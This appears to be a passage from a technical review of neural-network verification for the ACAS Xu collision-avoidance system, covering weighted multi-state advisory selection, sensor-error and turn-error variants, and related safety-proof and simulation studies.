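*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports mostly tighter bounds than a star-based competitor in similar time, while a branch-and-bound tool timed out on every ACAS Xu test. It counts COC having the best score as a violation of the second property, whereas the Reluplex paper counts COC having the worst score. Both papers treat a single network evaluation. A closed-loop calculation would need such bounds for every cell, which is far from feasible at an hour per cell, though small cells should be much quicker.

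### Several candidate states instead of one

The real ACAS Xu does not act on a single measured state. Julian and colleagues explain that it runs an unscented Kalman filter, which combines successive measurements into a set of candidate states *s*⁽ⁱ⁾ with weights *b*. The system then picks the advisory with the best weighted score:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

Here *Q* is the score from the table or network, and higher is better. Suppose the filter considers it equally likely that the intruder is slightly to the left or slightly to the right. With invented scores:

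| Candidate state | COC | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly left | −4 | −9 | −1 |
| Intruder slightly right | −4 | −1 | −9 |
| Weighted score | −4 | −5 | −5 |

The system chooses COC, although it is not the best advisory in either state. Julian and Kochenderfer's widened cells would include only strong left and strong right here. Their sensor-error analysis is sound for a system that evaluates one noisy state, but it does not cover a system that weighs several states.

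A stricter test would cover both systems. The analysis could discard an advisory only if one other advisory scored better at every point of the widened cell, because that other advisory would then also have the better weighted score, whatever the weights. This test would keep more advisories in each cell, so a proof would be even harder to complete than the one that failed.

The closed-loop studies also leave out the filter's smoothing. The filter combines successive measurements, so its estimate should change more slowly than the raw measurements and noise should cause fewer abrupt reversals, whereas the proofs allow a new worst-case error every second. However, distortions in the networks' scores matter more when the system adds up weighted scores from several states, because a network can match the table's advisory in every state and still give a different choice overall. Julian and colleagues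 trained on scores as well as advisories for this reason.

### Proposed variants and other recent work

Sheikhi and Bak propose adding imperfections to their benchmark one at a time:

| Imperfection | Proposed size | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Position disturbance | 100 ft | equals a 5% error at 2,000 ft, and is far smaller beyond that |
| Weak turns | 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second | the slack of 0.2 that the retrained HorizontalCAS networks passed |
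| Strong turns | 2.8 to 3.2 degrees per second | the same slack |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 0.25 s | a twelfth of the VerticalCAS pilot delay at most |

They publish no collision rates for these variants. Small turn errors add up over a long encounter. In Bak and Tran's fast-ownship collision, the ownship makes a weak right turn for 63 seconds. An error of 0.2 degrees per second over that time would change its heading by 12.6° and its position by about 6,000 ft, if the advisories stayed the same. A delay of 0.25 s before a strong turn leaves the heading 0.75° behind, which at 700 ft/s shifts the position by about 90 ft after ten seconds. A delay this short is realistic for an automatic response, but not for a remote pilot who has to read the advisory first.

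Proofs for other controllers account for sensor noise more directly. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes a vertical encounter in which the ownship measures the intruder's altitude with a standard deviation of 20 m and its vertical speed with one of 2 m/s. The safety proof assumes that unknown quantities lie between an upper and a lower bound, and measurements during flight tighten these bounds. For example, averaging 25 independent altitude readings would reduce the standard deviation from 20 m to 4 m. The guarantee is only as reliable as the bounds, and it applies to a safety layer that restricts a controller's actions, not to the ACAS Xu networks themselves.

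*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) starts from the collision avoidance system and works out how good the sensors must be, using camera-based detection of intruders as its example. In 200 simulated encounters, its simplified sensor models led to more NMACs than the real detection networks, so they were conservative, and they ranked the networks' safety in a similar order. These simulations are not a proof, but a reachability analysis could take its error size from a requirement of this kind instead of using a round 5%.

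Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, compared simulations of ACAS Xu with and without random variation and found large differences even for limited sensor errors. They also found that, for some encounter geometries and pilot models, the remotely piloted aircraft oscillate and never pass each other.

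They recommend that such systems also guide the pilot back to the planned route without triggering a new conflict, which suggests that the return contributes to the oscillation. The horizontal proofs that assume straight flight under COC leave out this return.
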